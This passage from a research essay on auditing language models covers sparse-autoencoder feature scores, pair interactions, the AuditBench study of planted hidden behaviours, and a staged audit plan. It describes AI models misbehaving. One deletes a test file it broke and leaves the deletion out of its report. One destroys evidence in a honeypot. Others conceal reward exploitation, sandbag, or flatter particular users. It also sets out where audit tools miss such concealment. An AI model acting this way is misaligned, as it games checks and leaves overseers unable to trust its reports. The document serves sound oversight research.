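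Testing pairs would not take many runs. The 14 vectors for Sonnet 4.5 form 91 pairs, so testing each pair on all 100 honeypot prompts would take 9,100 responses. Suppose suppressing either of two vectors raised the rate of misaligned actions from 0 to 2%, and suppressing both raised it to 20%. Their interaction would be 20 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 16 percentage points, which the auditors could not have detected by testing each vector individually. They would also need to suppress random pairs for comparison, because suppressing two vectors disturbs the model more than suppressing one does.

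Other results suggest that a feature's effect depends on its context. In Mythos Preview, features for transgressive actions encouraged such actions in some contexts and discouraged them in others. In one case, the model was searching for login credentials. Weakening an "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the search by leading the model to use ordinary methods, while moderately strengthening it reduced the search by leading the model to refuse. A single score cannot describe both effects. However, this is partly a nonlinear response to one feature, so it doesn't prove that two SAE features interact.

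The effects of individual features also changed during Mythos Preview's training, so Anthropic found it hard to explain changes in behaviour by changes in how active the features were. An auditor who reuses feature scores from an earlier version of a model could easily misread the new version.

### Audits of planted behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a frontier model, so these case studies cannot show how much an audit missed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and presenting fake solutions to impossible coding problems as real.

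The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent always had ordinary chat access, and most configurations added one tool. *Text completion* has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. *User sampling* has it write the user's next message, and *prefilling* supplies the first words of the model's reply. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a second model generated many varied prompts for the agent.

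| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not require access to the model's internals. The five tools that did were useful mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. The hardest models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool improved the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points.

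SAEs helped in some cases. In one set of models, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs using chat, eight of 16 using SAE features, and 15 of 16 using scaffolded prefilling.

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces useful evidence but doesn't help the auditing agent. On the model that faked coding solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for faked solutions. Steering models towards honesty made them report problems they did not have, which the agent wasted time investigating. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

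The gap may shrink with agents stronger than Haiku 4.5. The main results also come from one base model with deliberately planted behaviours, which may be easier to detect than problems that emerge in ordinary training.

Sheshadri and colleagues recount that Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. Four teams of human auditors looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it. In another 2025 exercise, however, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming, so better prompts are not always enough.

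A single internal feature can also reveal a planted objective if the dictionary is suitable. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained a shared feature dictionary on four models and applied it to a fifth. They used a second dictionary to describe only the activity the first could not reconstruct. They planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two 7-billion-parameter models. In all six test runs, the top-ranked feature in the second dictionary corresponded to the planted objective. For one model, they also tried an ordinary SAE and a dictionary trained on a pair of models, and both failed.

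This is good evidence that changing the dictionary can sometimes solve a problem that might seem to need interaction scores. But each planted objective was a narrow addition to an existing model. Such an addition is more likely to have its own feature than a harmful strategy built from ordinary skills is.

### How much interaction scores might add

In the honeypot about deleting evidence, neither the maintenance window nor the folder of old files is suspicious on its own, but together they gave the model a chance to destroy evidence. High single-feature scores for both would not show whether the model's response depended on having both.

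Neither the three system cards nor AuditBench documents a case in which single-feature analysis missed harm that an interaction method then found. In the closest case, single-feature analysis raised a false alarm. A faulty tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception suggested that the model might be lying. An attribution graph showed that the tool's output had competed with a correct answer the model had worked out earlier, and that the earlier answer determined what it reported.

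The graph gave a more benign explanation for how the model chose the number, but it did not fully clear the model of deception. Deception-related features were also active after the model gave the wrong report, and Anthropic thinks the model then recognised the report as misleading. In this case, tracing how several features contributed reduced suspicion, which is also useful to an overseer, but the auditors did not measure the joint effect of any pair of features.

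In a training task that ruled out modifying test files, Mythos Preview deleted one that its changes had broken and did not mention the deletion in its final report. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would react, but no SAE feature for grading was active. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. Pair scores based on the same SAE might also have missed the model's thinking about the grader.

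AuditBench gives reason to expect modest gains from simply adding more scores. Its SAE tool collected the 50 most active features at each token, and the agent needed several rounds of filtering to use them. Those 50 features form 1,225 pairs per token, so an interaction method would have to report only a few pairs, in words that help the agent choose what to test next. AuditBench does not show that interaction scores would fail, because none of its tools calculated them.

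Single-feature scores are the sensible place to start because they have already exposed concealment and the effects of SAE features are often nearly additive. Pair scores seem most useful when single-feature scores poorly predict the effects of new ablations, or when the effect of suppressing a feature varies across scenarios.

### Combinations missing from the test set

One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. This resembles an AND rule because the behaviour appears only when the user is an Anthropic researcher and wants feedback. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. The SAE tool read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts combined the two conditions, scoring them better could not have revealed the behaviour.

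Using scaffolded user sampling, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When asked to write user messages, the model wrote some from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated users from different AI companies. The tool succeeded because it supplied the missing input rather than a better explanation of an existing one.

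Attribution methods that work on existing inputs, whether they score single features or groups, cannot test a combination of cues that never appears in those inputs. If no transcript contains both cue A (nobody reviews the logs) and cue B (access to a payments account), masking parts of the transcripts cannot produce one that does.

Collecting more transcripts helps little if the combination of cues is very rare. The auditor can instead insert cues into new prompts. Forty worrying cues form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, few enough to test each one in a realistic task. These tests can reveal combinations of known cues but not a cue that nobody has listed. A second model that writes varied prompts can help find unlisted cues, and the auditor can then use attribution to explain any harmful response those prompts produce.

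An auditor could also activate a missing feature inside the model, for example by giving the model cue A while adding the SAE direction for cue B. This requires a feature for B, and the resulting activations may be unlike any the model would produce naturally. Suppressing test awareness similarly tries to create a missing condition, because no honeypot is a real situation. Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files only when its test awareness was suppressed.

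### A staged audit

An audit could start with single features and look for interactions only where they seem likely, so it does not need to calculate them all. An auditor with 10,000 transcripts, for example, could measure each model's response by the log probability of the action it took.

The first stage screens single features. The auditor runs the model once on each transcript, records its SAE features, and flags unusual activity related to deception, harm or test awareness. This takes 10,000 model passes.

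The second stage measures the additivity residual, the variation that single-feature scores do not explain. With Ma and colleagues' setup, this takes 384 passes per transcript, or 3.84 million for all 10,000 transcripts.

If each transcript contains 5,000 tokens, the model would have to process about 19 billion tokens. Many outside groups would find that a large job, though it is small for a developer that trains models on trillions of tokens. The SAEs for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview take their input from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. An auditor who saves the activations up to that layer has to rerun only the last third, which reduces the computation to the equivalent of about 1.3 million full passes. The reduction would be smaller for an earlier layer, where Ma and colleagues found larger interactions.

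The auditor could also measure the residual on fewer transcripts, for example 500 flagged ones and a random 500 of the rest. This would take 384,000 passes, a tenth of the full number. The random sample is needed because features that are harmful only in combination may not look suspicious in the first stage. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain a harmful combination, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 39% if only 0.1% do.

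In the third stage, the auditor fits pair scores where the residual is unusually large for that layer and kind of task. With 16 features tested on each transcript, the formula has 137 terms, made up of a constant, 16 single scores and 120 pair scores. The 384 passes from the second stage are enough to fit these terms and test the predictions. If the pair scores still predict poorly, the model may depend on a larger group of features or on a feature outside the 16.

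In the last stage, the auditor confirms the result by intervention. For each suspicious pair of features, the auditor has the model write new responses under four conditions: with neither feature removed, only the first removed, only the second removed, and both removed. At 50 responses per condition, each pair requires 200 responses. If about half the responses are harmful, the standard error of the interaction is about 14 percentage points, so only a very large effect could be detected reliably. Detecting an interaction of ten points would take about 400 responses per condition, or 1,600 per pair.

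| Stage | Work for 10,000 transcripts |
|---|---|
| Screen single features | 10,000 passes |
| Measure the additivity residual | 3.84 million passes, or 384,000 for a sample of 1,000 transcripts |
| Fit pairs where the residual is large | No new passes |
| Confirm by intervention | 200 to 1,600 new responses per suspicious pair |

Confirmation also needs a control, such as a similar-sized change that leaves the suspected features intact. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the choice of control. The study removed five features from models that check activity logs for signs of employee misconduct, and compared the effect with that of the most similar control. Two reasonable measures of similarity led to different controls. In 33 of 34 runs, moving at most 18% of the way from one measure towards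 the other was predicted to erase the apparent effect.

In one experiment, removing the features made the detector worse at predicting activity on days with misconduct, but no more than on matched normal days. The detector used those features, but the result did not show that they were specific to misconduct. An auditor should therefore choose the control before seeing the results and repeat the intervention on harmless transcripts that contain the same features.

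This audit requires the transcripts, an SAE for the model, and the ability to record and change activations during a run. The auditor needs either the model's weights or an interface through which the developer makes the changes. In late 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*), and OpenAI agreed to embedded assessments by four organisations within agreed scopes (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Evaluators who see only a model's outputs could apply the same stages to sentences in the prompt, but could not test whether internal features combine.
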